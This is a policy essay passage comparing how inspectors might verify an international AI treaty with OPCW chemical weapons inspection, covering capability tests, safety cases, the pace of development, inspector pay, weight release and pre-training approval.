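A chemical inspector has to establish whether a substance is present, which a laboratory test can determine. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that an AI inspector would have to decide whether a capability is dangerous. A treaty could spare inspectors that judgement by banning only what they can count or confirm, such as a training run above a certain size or the release of a model that failed a set test. The people who write the rule would then decide what is dangerous, and they would have more time and could take expert advice.

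This makes inspection possible, but inspectors could enforce a badly chosen test perfectly and still miss the danger. Baker and colleagues treat writing good rules as a separate, unsolved problem. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods says that measuring what frontier models can do remains difficult, though the science might catch up if an agreement slowed development. It also suggests requiring a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a particular use of AI is safe. Airlines and oil companies already use safety cases.

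The speed of AI development would strain any set of rules. The OPCW's inspection procedures have needed little change since 1997, while AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. The OPCW took two years to list the Novichok agents, and in that time an AI treaty could fall a generation of models behind. The EU partly avoids this problem because the European Commission can change the EU's computing threshold without a full vote of Parliament. Treaty members might not give an international agency that much freedom. However, inspectors would spend much of their time on chips, buildings and records, which change more slowly than models.

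Pay is also an obstacle. International arms inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW already loses expertise because it limits staff to seven years' service. An AI inspectorate would need some top engineers to judge whether training records made sense, though not to count chips.

Governments could afford well-paid inspectors. A hundred at $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year, more than the OPCW spends on all its verification but less than a thousandth of what Anthropic raised when it went public. However, the OPCW's members are late in paying even its present budget. A developer might also worry that a well-paid inspector would later join a competitor. Secrecy agreements like the OPCW's would last five years after inspectors leave, longer than most AI secrets last, but a breach would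 be as hard to prove as it is in chemistry.

A routine visit to a chemical plant can be useful months after production, because the stocks, records and traces are still there. A visit to an AI developer might come too late because, as Ansari notes, nobody can recall or repair copies of a model's weights once the company has published them. Large models run to terabytes, which may make theft easier to notice, but that does not help when the company publishes the weights itself.

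Inspectors would therefore have to check a model before its release, and perhaps before its training. Scher and colleagues would require advance approval for any training run above 10²² operations. The Convention does not require most chemical companies to get the OPCW's approval before they start production.
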